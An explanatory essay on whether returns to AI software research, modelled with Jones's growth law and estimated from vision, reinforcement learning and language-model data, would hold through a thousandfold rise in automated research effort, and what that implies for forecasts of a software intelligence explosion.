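# Do Returns to AI Software Research Hold When Research Effort Grows a Thousandfold?

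## The growth law behind forecasts of AI software progress

AI systems improve partly because developers buy more computing power ("compute") and partly because they use it better, through improved training methods, model designs, data and code. These software gains are usually measured by software efficiency, the AI performance that a unit of compute yields. If software efficiency doubles, half the compute gives the same result. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

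People did almost all of that work. AI systems now do a growing share of it, and if they come to do all of it, the result is a feedback loop. Better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, and their work improves the software further. In the extreme case, called a software intelligence explosion, AI progress keeps accelerating through software improvements alone.

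In most published models, whether the loop accelerates or fades depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Researchers estimated this exponent mostly from 2012 to 2024 data, when humans did the research and effort grew modestly compared with what automation could bring. Forecasters then apply it to a workforce at least a thousand times larger. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, and the relation that fits the observed range may or may not hold for ten more.

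### Jones's law

The formula comes from the economics of growth. In the models that Paul Romer and others published around 1990, each researcher added a fixed percentage to the stock of knowledge, so a growing population of researchers should have made growth itself speed up. The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialized economies contradicted this, and he modified Romer's model to fit. Applied to AI, with A for software efficiency and R for research input (the effective amount of research labor, human or automated, at work at one time), Jones's law is

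dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

in the notation of Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The left side is the speed of progress, the efficiency gained per unit of time. The constant δ sets the overall scale and plays no part in what follows.

The parallel-effort exponent λ measures how much faster research progresses when more researchers work at once. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. Below 1, it less than doubles the speed, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's results, which economists call "stepping on toes". At λ = 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers.

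The last term carries the influence of past progress on present progress, which can go either way. Earlier discoveries make today's researchers more productive. But Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, also compares research to a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. The difficulty exponent β captures the net result, and it is easiest to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns speed into a percentage growth rate:

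growth rate of A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

With β = 1, each doubling of software efficiency halves the percentage growth that a research staff of a given size can deliver. With β = 0, growth does not slow as efficiency rises, as in Romer's version. AI research has already made some of its easy discoveries. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and better balancing a model's size against the amount of data it learns from.

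### What a steady trend reveals

Suppose that research input and software efficiency each grow at a constant percentage rate. The growth rate of A can stay constant only if R^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, so λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of A. Rearranged, that gives

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R)

This ratio, r, is the returns to research. If research input grows 20% a year and efficiency grows 24%, r is 1.2, so each doubling of research input brings 1.2 doublings of efficiency over the long run. The same equation implies that steady progress needs a steadily growing workforce. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, draws this conclusion for whole economies, arguing that exponential growth in income per head cannot continue without population growth.

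A steady trend determines only the ratio of λ to β. A field with λ = 0.8 and β = 1 follows the same long-run path as one with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, although the two would respond quite differently to a sudden rise in effort. The value of r also depends on how efficiency is measured. Efficiency has no natural unit, as Tadepalli points out, and using A² in place of A would double r. So a statement such as "r is above 1" means little until someone specifies what A measures.

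### When software does the research

The feedback loop supplies a natural choice of yardstick. Let automated systems do all the research on a fixed stock of compute, and choose A so that doubling it doubles the effective workforce. Then R = cA for some constant c, and Jones's law becomes

growth rate of A = δ c^λ A^(λ−β)

The sign of λ − β determines whether growth speeds up or slows down. If λ is larger, r exceeds 1 and the growth rate rises with efficiency, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If β is larger, r is below 1 and growth slows. If the two are equal, r is 1 and growth stays exponential. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses Ajeya Cotra's names for the first two outcomes, "foom" and "fizzle".

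Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) explains the threshold with a numerical example. A system with 200 units of input produces 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of that, 2 units, so its inputs grow by 1%. Later it has 400 units of input. If output has doubled to 40, the system reinvests 4 units and growth stays at 1%. If output has quadrupled to 80, it reinvests 8 units and growth rises to 2%.

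The assumption that R rises in proportion to A is safer for some kinds of software progress than for others. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider two kinds in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* With inference efficiency (less compute to run a model of given ability), the assumption holds almost by definition, since halving the compute needed to run an AI researcher allows twice as many. With training efficiency (less compute to train a model of given ability), the same chips yield better researchers rather than more of them, so one has to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to their quality. Chan and colleagues call that step potentially questionable. Their derivation also leaves out limits on data and on compute for experiments.

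Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects to the name "intelligence explosion" for a model in which A is efficiency, because such a model describes an explosion of labor, with ever more researchers of the same ability. Ord treats the model as something like a lower bound, since the systems could also work on making themselves smarter. When r is above 1, A goes to infinity at a finite date in the model, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The formula would have to fail before then, at the latest when efficiency reaches some limit.

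Chan and colleagues also estimate how quickly the loop would accelerate. They average published estimates across three fields of AI to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times faster after about a year and a half. By then, efficiency and research input have each grown about 370-fold. The forecast therefore depends on the exponents staying constant across most of a thousandfold increase in research input. It also uses a λ above 1, which would mean that extra researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way.

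### Other papers' symbols

Several of these works write the same law in different notation, and two of the differences can mislead. Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, the total exponent on A in the formula for dA/dt once software does the research. Both r and the returns to research, λ/β, have a threshold of 1, but their values usually differ elsewhere. For example, when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the returns are 1.2 and r is 1.1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, follow Jones in writing φ for 1 − β, so a higher φ means ideas stay easier to find. Their threshold, φ + λ > 1, is equivalent to λ > β and applies when research labor can readily replace compute.

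| Work | Research input | Exponent on A in dA/dt | Condition for acceleration | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | R | 1 − β | λ > β in the simple case above | none needed |
| Epoch AI | E | 1 − β | λ/β > 1 | R = E |
| Chan and colleagues | E | 1 − β | λ/β > 1 | R = E |
| Jones | L or H, with subscript A | φ | not applied to AI | β = 1 − φ |
| Whitfill and Wu | F, a mix of compute and labor | φ | φ + λ > 1 | β = 1 − φ |
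| Ord | L | 1 − β | 1 + λ − β > 1 | Ord's r = 1 + β(λ/β − 1) |

From here on, r always means λ/β.

### A single thousandfold jump

The feedback loop combines a bigger workforce with continued workforce growth. To consider the effect of size alone, suppose that research input jumps a thousandfold overnight and then stays constant.

Progress immediately speeds up by a factor of 1000^λ, which is 1,000 at λ = 1, about 250 at λ = 0.8 and about 32 at λ = 0.5. As research gets harder, the growth rate then falls in proportion to A^(−β). It returns to its old value once A^β has risen by a factor of 1000^λ, which means A has risen by a factor of 1000^r. That is a gain of about 250-fold at r = 0.8, 1,000-fold at r = 1 and about 4,000-fold at r = 1.2. Growth keeps slowing after that because the workforce no longer expands. Economists would call this a level effect. In Jones's 2004 model, moving more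 people into research permanently raises the stock of knowledge but does not change its long-run growth rate.

The total gain depends on r, but how fast it comes depends on the individual values of λ and β. If efficiency had been doubling every four and a half months, then with λ = 0.8 and β = 1 the 250-fold gain takes about six and a half months, and four of its eight doublings fall in the first twelve days. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, r and the total gain are the same, but the initial speed-up is only 16-fold and the gain takes about a year. The first timetable is hard to believe, because a single frontier training run can last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Jones's law doesn't rule it out because it has no term for the time an experiment takes.

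With the feedback included again, the threshold at r = 1 is less decisive than it first appears. If research input jumps a thousandfold and then rises in step with efficiency, again with λ = 0.8 and β = 1, progress fizzles by the criterion above. Yet growth returns to its old rate only after efficiency has risen a trillionfold, and efficiency would very likely reach some limit long before that. If the exponents hold over the whole range, which is doubtful, forecasters should expect a huge burst of progress whether r is above or below 1.

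### How large the jump could be

A thousandfold increase is a round number, but not an extravagant one. Chan and colleagues put the number of researchers at today's frontier companies in the thousands. For comparison, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives Anthropic's headcount at the end of September 2026, which includes all staff, not only researchers.

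Chan and colleagues estimate how many expert-level automated researchers one developer's existing compute could run. They think OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that language models produce). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, or a range of 2 million to 200 million if the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. Compared with a staff of 5,000, that is an increase of 400-fold to 40,000-fold.

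The method came from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, which estimated 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about how many tokens equal a given amount of human work. Epoch AI gets 80 million workers if it uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, and 2.4 million to 24 million if it uses the number of tokens a model needed for software tasks that human programmers had been timed on. Dividing OpenAI's compute by a rough estimate of a human brain's computing power gives about 100,000.

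All these counts assume that the company devotes all its inference compute to the work in question. If nine-tenths of it went to serving customers, the multiples of 400 and 40,000 would drop to 40 and 4,000. The counts also assume that systems good enough to replace expert researchers would need no more compute to run than present ones, which may be optimistic. Software progress, however, would raise the counts. Chan and colleagues expect that, under full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, growth that took the US researcher population seven decades.

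Economists have tested laws of this type against growth of a few percent a year, and Chan and colleagues warn that they may not carry over to very large amounts of research labor. Taken literally, the formula implies that unlimited labor would produce unlimited progress instantly, which cannot be right when some problems have to be solved in sequence. Cunningham and colleagues keep Jones's framework but let the exponents change as efficiency rises, so a feedback loop strong enough to accelerate today could still weaken later. The standard version assumes that λ and β are constant, and the data used to estimate them come from research staffed by humans, at the low end of the range of research effort.

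## How returns were estimated from past software progress

When trends are steady, the quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. In computer vision (software that recognizes images), the compute required for a fixed score on a standard test halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, so efficiency doubled about 13.3 times. Over the same decade, the number of people publishing on vision with deep learning (the many-layered neural networks behind modern AI) doubled about 9.2 times. Dividing 13.3 by 9.2 gives an r of about 1.45.

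The nine months and the 1.45 come from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), and the growth in the number of authors is calculated from them. The survey calls dividing efficiency growth by input growth the naive method and recommends it only for rough calculations. It is exact when input and efficiency both grow at constant rates, but can be badly wrong otherwise. If a field's staff never grows, efficiency still rises slowly under Jones's law, so dividing by an input growth of zero gives an infinite r, whatever the true exponents are. Slow growth in staff can produce a milder version of the same error. For computer chess, the naive method gave 2.4, almost three times the 0.83 from a full fit to the data.

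### Fitting the whole formula

The other methods try to estimate λ and β themselves. Adding up Jones's law over a stretch of time gives

A₂^β − A₁^β = βδ ∫ R^λ dt

where A₁ and A₂ are software efficiency at the start and the end. In words, A^β rises in proportion to accumulated research, with λ setting how much a larger staff adds at any moment. The equation has three unknowns (λ, β and δ), so a researcher needs at least three intervals, and therefore four dated measurements of efficiency. Allowing for random variation takes at least one more.

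With enough measurements, linear regression can do the job. Taking logarithms of the growth-rate form of Jones's law gives

log(growth rate of A) = log δ + λ log R − β log A

and the regression finds the λ and β that fit best. Efficiency has to rise in every interval, since zero has no logarithm, and the intervals have to be short enough that research input barely changes within them.

Maximum likelihood can also handle a series that sometimes stalls or falls. The researcher adds random shocks to Jones's law and picks the exponents that make the observed history most probable. Erdil and colleagues prefer this method when data are plentiful, but its estimates depend heavily on the assumed pattern of shocks. Software often improves in jumps, so a model that allows only small, symmetric shocks can get the exponents wrong.

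AI research rarely offers that much data. For vision and most other fields, the only output figure is one average growth rate covering several years. Erdil and colleagues therefore use Bayesian inference. They start with a prior, a very wide spread of possible exponents, and give more weight to those that predict the observed growth rate well. Their prior for r has a median of 1 and puts 90% of its weight between 0.027 and 37.5. Updating on the single growth rate for vision narrows the 90% range to 0.82–2.42, with a median of 1.44.

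Most of the information in this estimate comes from the formula rather than the single data point. If Jones's law holds with constant exponents, and effort and efficiency have both grown many times over, then r must be close to the ratio of their growth rates unless λ is very small. The survey's prior also makes steady exponential growth the typical outcome, which considerably affects the results. The Bayesian median of 1.44 is therefore unsurprisingly close to the naive estimate of 1.45. One data point is not enough to check whether the formula fits, or even whether the number of authors affects progress.

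### Estimates for three AI fields

The survey's other AI field is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Output here means sample efficiency, which doubles when a system needs half as much practice to reach a fixed score. It doubled every 11 months between 2015 and 2019, for a total of 4.4 doublings. Input, measured by the number of authors, grew about sixfold, or 2.6 doublings. The ratio of output doublings to input doublings is about 1.7, and the Bayesian median is 1.58.

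Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, re-estimate returns for both fields and add an estimate for language models. For that estimate, they measure output by training efficiency and input by the number of papers that OpenAlex, a database of research publications, labels as both natural language processing and deep learning. Chan and colleagues instead describe the input measure as a count of unique authors. The main study of training efficiency covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found, as Tadepalli reports, that the compute required for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. If Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of 1.89 is close to the plain ratio, the paper count grew by roughly 70% a year.

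Chan and colleagues report three central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for vision is 1.26, so the lowest is presumably for reinforcement learning. The 90% interval lies wholly above 1 only for language models.

The table below extends Tadepalli's comparison with two more works, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and Davidson and Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025).

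| Work | Field and research input | Central r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Vision, paper authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, paper authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess, tests of new code | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Forethought | Several fields | none | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
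| Ho and Whitfill | Vision, papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning, papers | about 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models, lab staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

Most of the central values in the table are above 1, but they are weaker corroboration than their number suggests because they largely come from applying one approach to overlapping data. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their work and Forethought's both draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. Besiroglu is also an author of the survey. Ho is an author of both the survey and the 2025 estimates, which use the same Bayesian method.

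The vision figures don't settle whether returns hold over a thousandfold increase in research effort, even though the number of authors doubled nine times, a roughly 600-fold increase. That growth took a decade, so it is weak evidence about a jump within months. It also started from a very low base, since few vision researchers used deep learning in 2012, and those who later switched to it count as new input. Most importantly, an average over the whole decade doesn't show whether the last few doublings of effort brought as much progress as the first few.

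### Counting lab staff and compute

The number of papers is an imperfect measure of research at companies that publish only part of their work, so Ho and Whitfill make a second estimate for language models from OpenAI's staff and computing budget between 2022 and 2025. They use continuous growth rates, where 0.69 a year means doubling every year. Staff grew at 0.85 a year (about 2.3-fold) and spending on compute at 1.3 (about 3.7-fold).

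To combine the two, they weight each by its share of research spending. They guess that compute accounts for 59% to 75% and settle on about two-thirds. Research input then grows at

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

Training efficiency grew at about 1.1 a year, so r is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. If only staff count as research input, r is 1.1/0.85, or 1.29. So r for the same field can be 1.89, 1.29 or 0.96 depending on what counts as research input, and only the lowest is below the threshold.

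Tadepalli also uses lab staff but changes the numerator. The size of an automated workforce depends on inference efficiency, so the main ingredient is the falling price of running open-weight models, which anyone can download, at a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, that price fell 3.2-fold a year, a continuous rate of 1.17. Because this figure rests on few models and a short period, Tadepalli gives it half the weight and divides the rest equally among three estimates of training efficiency:

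- 0.99 a year for language models, from the study of 231 models;
- 0.92 for computer vision;
- 0.09 for language-model improvements that work equally well at any scale of training.

The weighted average is 0.92. For the denominator, OpenAI's staff grew at 0.85 a year and headcount across AI labs at about 0.88, which Tadepalli averages to 0.86. So

r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Each doubling of research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the twofold gain that would keep a fully automated loop going at a constant rate. In Tadepalli's simulations, which vary both growth rates within their plausible ranges, the gain is more than twofold (r > 1) in 56% of cases.

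The estimates behind the average vary widely. Dividing each of the four rates by 0.86 gives 1.36, 1.15, 1.07 and 0.10. The last would mean that doubling research input improves efficiency by only 7%. Its source attributes most of the historical gains to changes that help only in large training runs, and excludes those changes.

Tadepalli also points out that the growth rates cover different periods. The staff data are mostly from late 2022 onward, the inference prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and the other efficiency data from roughly a decade beginning in 2012. If labs began hiring faster in late 2022, the mismatch probably lowers the estimate, because under Jones's law efficiency growth responds to faster hiring only gradually, and data from before the change cannot reflect it.

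### Which way the errors push

Because r depends only on growth rates, undercounting by a constant proportion does not change the estimate. If a database always misses half of a field's researchers, its count still doubles when the field doubles. An undercount does distort the estimate when the missing part grows at a different rate from the measured part.

Measures of research input can miss contributions from other fields. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network. These owe much to computer vision research, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the people who contributed to the transformer. Ho and Whitfill think staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in academia than in AI companies. If so, counting only companies overstates the growth of total research input and makes the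 estimate of r too low.

This error could be very large. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by about 23% a year, according to Tadepalli, or 0.21 in continuous terms. Dividing 0.92 by 0.21 instead of 0.86 gives an r of about 4.4. One reason to prefer the narrower count, given by Ho and Whitfill, is that ideas from outside the big companies may often fail at the scale of those companies' models. No one has measured how often that happens, so the right denominator could be almost anywhere between 0.21 and 0.86.

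If unpublished work inside companies grew faster than the published literature, paper counts understate the growth of research input and make the estimate of r too high. The lower estimates based on OpenAI's staff and budget are consistent with this. Headcounts can make the estimate too low, because a lab that doubles its staff may hire people less productive than those it already has. Effective research input then grows more slowly than headcount.

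On the output side, most estimates for language models leave out post-training gains, which come from fine-tuning a finished model, better prompts, or software that lets the model use tools. Forethought cites an analysis in which single innovations of this kind often cut the compute needed in particular domains by more than a factor of five, and occasionally by a factor of about a hundred. A fivefold gain spread evenly over 2012 to 2023 would add 0.15 a year to a growth rate of 0.99, raising r by about 15%. Several such gains would raise it further, so leaving them out biases r downward. Forethought uses a six-month doubling time for both training and inference efficiency, partly to allow for this. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, that would make r about 1.6.

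It is harder to say whether measuring training efficiency instead of inference efficiency raises or lowers r. Chan and colleagues consider it unknown whether returns are similar under the two measures. In the only direct comparison in Tadepalli's data, the growth rates are similar, with a log rate of 1.17 a year (about 3.2-fold) for inference efficiency and 0.99 (about 2.7-fold) for the training efficiency of language models. However, the 90% interval for the inference figure is wide, from 1.5-fold to almost sevenfold a year. Sample efficiency in reinforcement learning is less closely related to the size of an automated workforce. Epoch AI warns that the threshold at r = 1 does not have its exact meaning for reinforcement learning or vision.

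The direction of the bias from using average growth rates is also unclear. Using an average means assuming that progress was steady, but Ho and Whitfill suspect that it sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If so, a long-run average would understate the recent pace. Whether it would also understate r depends on how quickly research input was growing at the time.

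The average doubling times are uncertain, and the published intervals for r may not fully reflect this. For vision, the 95% interval on the nine-month doubling time runs from 4 to 25 months, but the survey's Bayesian update appears to take nine months as given. Dividing the growth rates implied by those two extremes by the growth in the number of authors would put r anywhere from 0.5 to 3.3, a wider range than the survey's 0.82–2.42. For language models, the 8.4-month doubling time has a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, more than a threefold range even before accounting for uncertainty about input. Having so few data points doesn't bias r in either direction, but it weakens the claim that r for language models is above 1, because the lower end of the published interval for r, 1.07, leaves little room for error.

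Chan and colleagues add that the estimates are probably biased upward because compute grew rapidly over the same years. Another problem is that progress may increase research effort as well as result from it, because promising fields attract researchers. Erdil and colleagues raise this problem for chess and conclude that it could bias the estimate in either direction. It applies at least as strongly to deep learning, which drew in many newcomers because it was working.

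### Why the data do not separate λ from β

In the regression equation above, a steady trend determines only the ratio of λ to β. When research input and efficiency both grow at constant rates, log R and log A rise linearly. The term λ log R − β log A is then constant for any pair of exponents with the right ratio, and δ adjusts to offset the value of that constant.

Real records are never perfectly steady, but many come close. Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb that if the correlation between log R and log A is ρ, the effective number of observations for separating the exponents is the actual number multiplied by 1 − ρ². For the US economy between 1948 and 2014, the correlation between researcher numbers and productivity is 0.974, so the 67 yearly observations are equivalent to only about three. The best fit has λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5. The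 estimate of r is much tighter, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, but it assumes that λ is above zero. The data don't establish this, because they are also statistically compatible with a λ of zero, at which extra researchers would make no difference to progress.

The exponents are even less certain for AI fields. In vision, the 90% range for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.0 and the range for β from 0.22 to 4.1. The top of each range is about 20 times the bottom, compared with three times for r. The median λ is 1.41. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic and attribute them to the shortage of data, but they hope the ratio is still informative.

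Forecasting speed requires the individual exponents, not just their ratio, r. Chan and colleagues use exponents of 1.40 and 1.01, which give an r of about 1.39. Halving both leaves r unchanged and would fit a steady historical record equally well. But their tenfold acceleration would then take about 32 months instead of 17, and efficiency would have to rise more than 130,000-fold along the way instead of about 370-fold.

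Researchers cannot estimate either λ or β from a single average growth rate. They need a period in which research effort changed pace abruptly, so that they can estimate λ from the immediate response of progress and β from the slowdown afterward. Erdil and colleagues could estimate the two exponents separately only for computer chess, where they had daily figures for research input and 255 measurements of efficiency.

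## The case that measured returns will persist

The simplest forecast is that r stays at its measured value as research effort multiplies. Its defenders accept that r must fall eventually but see little reason to expect that soon, and r would not have to stay above 1 for long to transform AI. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the fullest case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They estimate a 30–60% chance of a software intelligence explosion if AI takes over all AI research, hardware stays fixed and people do not hold progress back. Chan and colleagues make a similar argument, but it is not independent because Davidson is one of them.

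### Why the exponents might stay constant

Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles when the cumulative work on it doubles. If research effort grows steadily, this gives the same value as comparing growth rates. If r is constant, going from one million to two million researcher-years of total work improves software by the same factor as going from one thousand to two thousand did.

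Their theoretical argument starts from a field with many independent problems whose difficulty varies by orders of magnitude. Suppose the number of problems that take 10 to 100 researcher-years equals the number that take 100 to 1,000. Each tenfold increase in cumulative work then solves about the same number of further problems. If each solution improves efficiency by a similar percentage, efficiency also grows by a similar factor each time, so r is constant. The argument fails where harder problems become scarcer. It also concerns only the total amount of work, so it does not show whether 10,000 researchers could do in a month what ten could do in 80 years.

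Most of the empirical support comes from experience curves. In industries such as aerospace and shipbuilding, the cost of a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. For transistors and solar panels, the pattern has held for decades, across several orders of magnitude in production and cost. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that these curves track goods produced rather than research done, and that the savings are often attributed to practice on the job. But research spending on transistors and solar panels also grew exponentially, so these two cases may be more direct evidence about research.

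Computer hardware is a precedent for a high r. Davidson earlier estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research has historically produced about seven doublings of computing power per dollar, and about five for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022. Both figures are probably too high for a comparison with software, because they include savings from mass production as well as gains from research, and because much of the extra money paid for more expensive experiments rather than more researchers. Even at half those values, r for hardware would be well above 1.

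All these records built up over decades. They make it plausible that r would hold through a thousandfold increase in cumulative work, but they are much weaker evidence about a thousandfold increase in the number of researchers working at once. Eth and Davidson call most of their support for the formula speculative or indirect, and they list the formula among the assumptions that could overturn their analysis if wrong.

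### Room to improve, and better researchers

A steady trend can also end because little remains to improve. Eth and Davidson see no good reason for that limit to lie just above the first systems able to do all AI research. Humans were the first animals capable of science, and presumably not the most intelligent that could exist. The first fully automated researchers will also probably need orders of magnitude more computation to train than a human brain uses by adulthood, which suggests they could be trained more efficiently. If AI takes over AI research sooner, people will have used up less of the available improvement, and r is more likely to still be above 1.

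Another argument is that research input can grow a thousandfold without a thousandfold increase in the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden count a gain in ability as a doubling of software if it speeds up progress as much as doubling the number of copies would. If, for example, tripling the staff and raising every researcher's ability by one standard deviation each sped up progress by a factor of 1.5, they would count that gain in ability as a tripling of research input. A thousandfold increase would then take a little over six such steps and speed up progress about 13-fold.

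On this reading, the formula could remain accurate even if no number of ordinary researchers could produce the same speed-up. Chan and colleagues make the related point that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, treating gains in ability as extra headcount understates them. But the argument holds only if the sixth step in ability helps about as much as the first, and there are few people, if any, to test that on.

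Automated researchers might also work together better than people. Human teams coordinate through language, which is slow and imperfect, whereas AI systems might exchange their internal representations directly. Davidson and Houlden guess that this could be worth a factor of 3 to 10. Better coordination would reduce duplicated work and so raise λ. But copies of one model might tend to have the same ideas, which would lower λ.

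### From field data to an estimate of r

Eth and Davidson start from estimates of r for separate fields. The central values range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that test whether a logical formula can be true, with vision at 1.4. They add a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. The median improvement in algorithms for very large problems was 28% a year, while the numbers of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, which they advise treating with particular caution.

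Eth and Davidson then adjust r upward for two kinds of progress that the field data mostly miss, post-training improvements and new capabilities. Post-training gains multiply the gains from better training algorithms. Anthropic once informally estimated that post-training was worth a threefold increase in training compute each year, about the same as the 2.8-fold it cited for algorithms. If the two are that similar, counting both doubles r. New capabilities might double it again. Doubling the vision estimate twice would give 5.6, but Eth and Davidson settle on a range of 1 to 4.

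That range assumes compute keeps growing, as it did while researchers collected the data. In a software intelligence explosion it does not grow, so researchers cannot run ever more experiments. They also lose a source of easy discoveries, because each new scale of hardware has let them look for algorithms that work only at that scale. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their range to 0.5–2. They favor the low end if progress requires large experiments, and the high end if techniques that need little compute, such as better prompting, can produce much of the progress.

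Davidson and Houlden later made similar adjustments one at a time, starting from vision alone.

| Adjustment | Eth and Davidson | Davidson and Houlden |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.8 to about 4 | 1.4 |
| New or better capabilities | up to double | double, to 2.8 |
| Post-training and similar gains | up to double | 1.45 times, to 4 |
| No growth in compute for experiments | part of a cut to 0.5–2 | cut to 3 |
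| No new scales of hardware | part of the same cut | cut to 1.7 |
| Returns worsening by 2030 | none | cut to 1.2 |
| Final range | 0.5–2 | 0.4–3.6 |

The last cut assumes that r falls before full automation begins, which is inconsistent with constant exponents. The final value of 1.2 is close to the starting value of 1.4 only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel.

Critics of this kind of modeling object that equations and simulations make rough guesses look more authoritative than they are, and that casual readers will mistake the output for a measurement. Davidson replies that the model is very simple, and that writing it down shows what the guesses imply and lets others change them. Davidson and Houlden call their work a back-of-the-envelope calculation, warn against trusting the exact numbers, and provide an online version where readers can enter their own.

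Their openness makes it easy to see how much their estimate of r depends on single guesses. They had two rough estimates for the effect of better capabilities, 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity, and they chose 2. If the other steps stay the same, using 1.7 lowers r to about 1.0, which is the threshold, while using 2.5 raises it to about 1.5, comfortably above the threshold.

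### How quickly progress would accelerate

Chan and colleagues skip these adjustments. Their forecast of tenfold faster progress in about a year and a half uses the average exponents from Ho and Whitfill, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Since λ − β = 0.39, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and progress becomes ten times faster after log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and each later one taking 76% as long as the last, the total time is

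4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks. The first three doublings take ten and a half months, and the last three take two months. If the formula continued to hold, efficiency would become infinite less than two months later.

The weak point in this calculation is its λ of 1.40, which implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6, although they know of no good evidence for any particular value. Halving both of Chan and colleagues' exponents, to λ = 0.70 and β = 0.505, brings λ into the usual range without changing r.

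| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.70, β = 0.505 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 76% | 87% |
| Pace after 17 months, relative to the start | just over 10 times | about 2 times |
| Doublings needed for a tenfold faster pace | 8.5 | 17 |
| Time needed for a tenfold faster pace | 17 months | 32 months |

After 17 months, efficiency has risen about 500-fold in the first case and about 30-fold in the second. Past data on r cannot show which case is closer to the truth. The slower case also requires a stronger assumption, because r has to stay constant for twice as many doublings before progress is ten times faster.

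Davidson and Houlden's own exponent is even lower, at 0.3. They reduce it from 0.6 because labor is only one input to research, alongside compute. With this exponent and r at 1.39, a tenfold acceleration from the same starting pace would take about six years and almost a trillionfold gain in efficiency.

In another respect, 17 months is a cautious figure, because the calculation starts from the current pace of progress and leaves out the sudden jump in research input that full automation would bring. Chan and colleagues argue that such a jump could matter a great deal, since AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers. That is a good reason to doubt that λ is close to zero, but the effect of such a cut is a poor guide to the benefit of a thousandfold increase.

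In this calculation, a thousandfold increase in research input cuts the first doubling time to about 12 minutes with λ = 1.40 and to 26 hours with λ = 0.70. Neither time is credible while a large training run takes months, so even if r carries over to a much larger workforce, the λ used here almost certainly does not.

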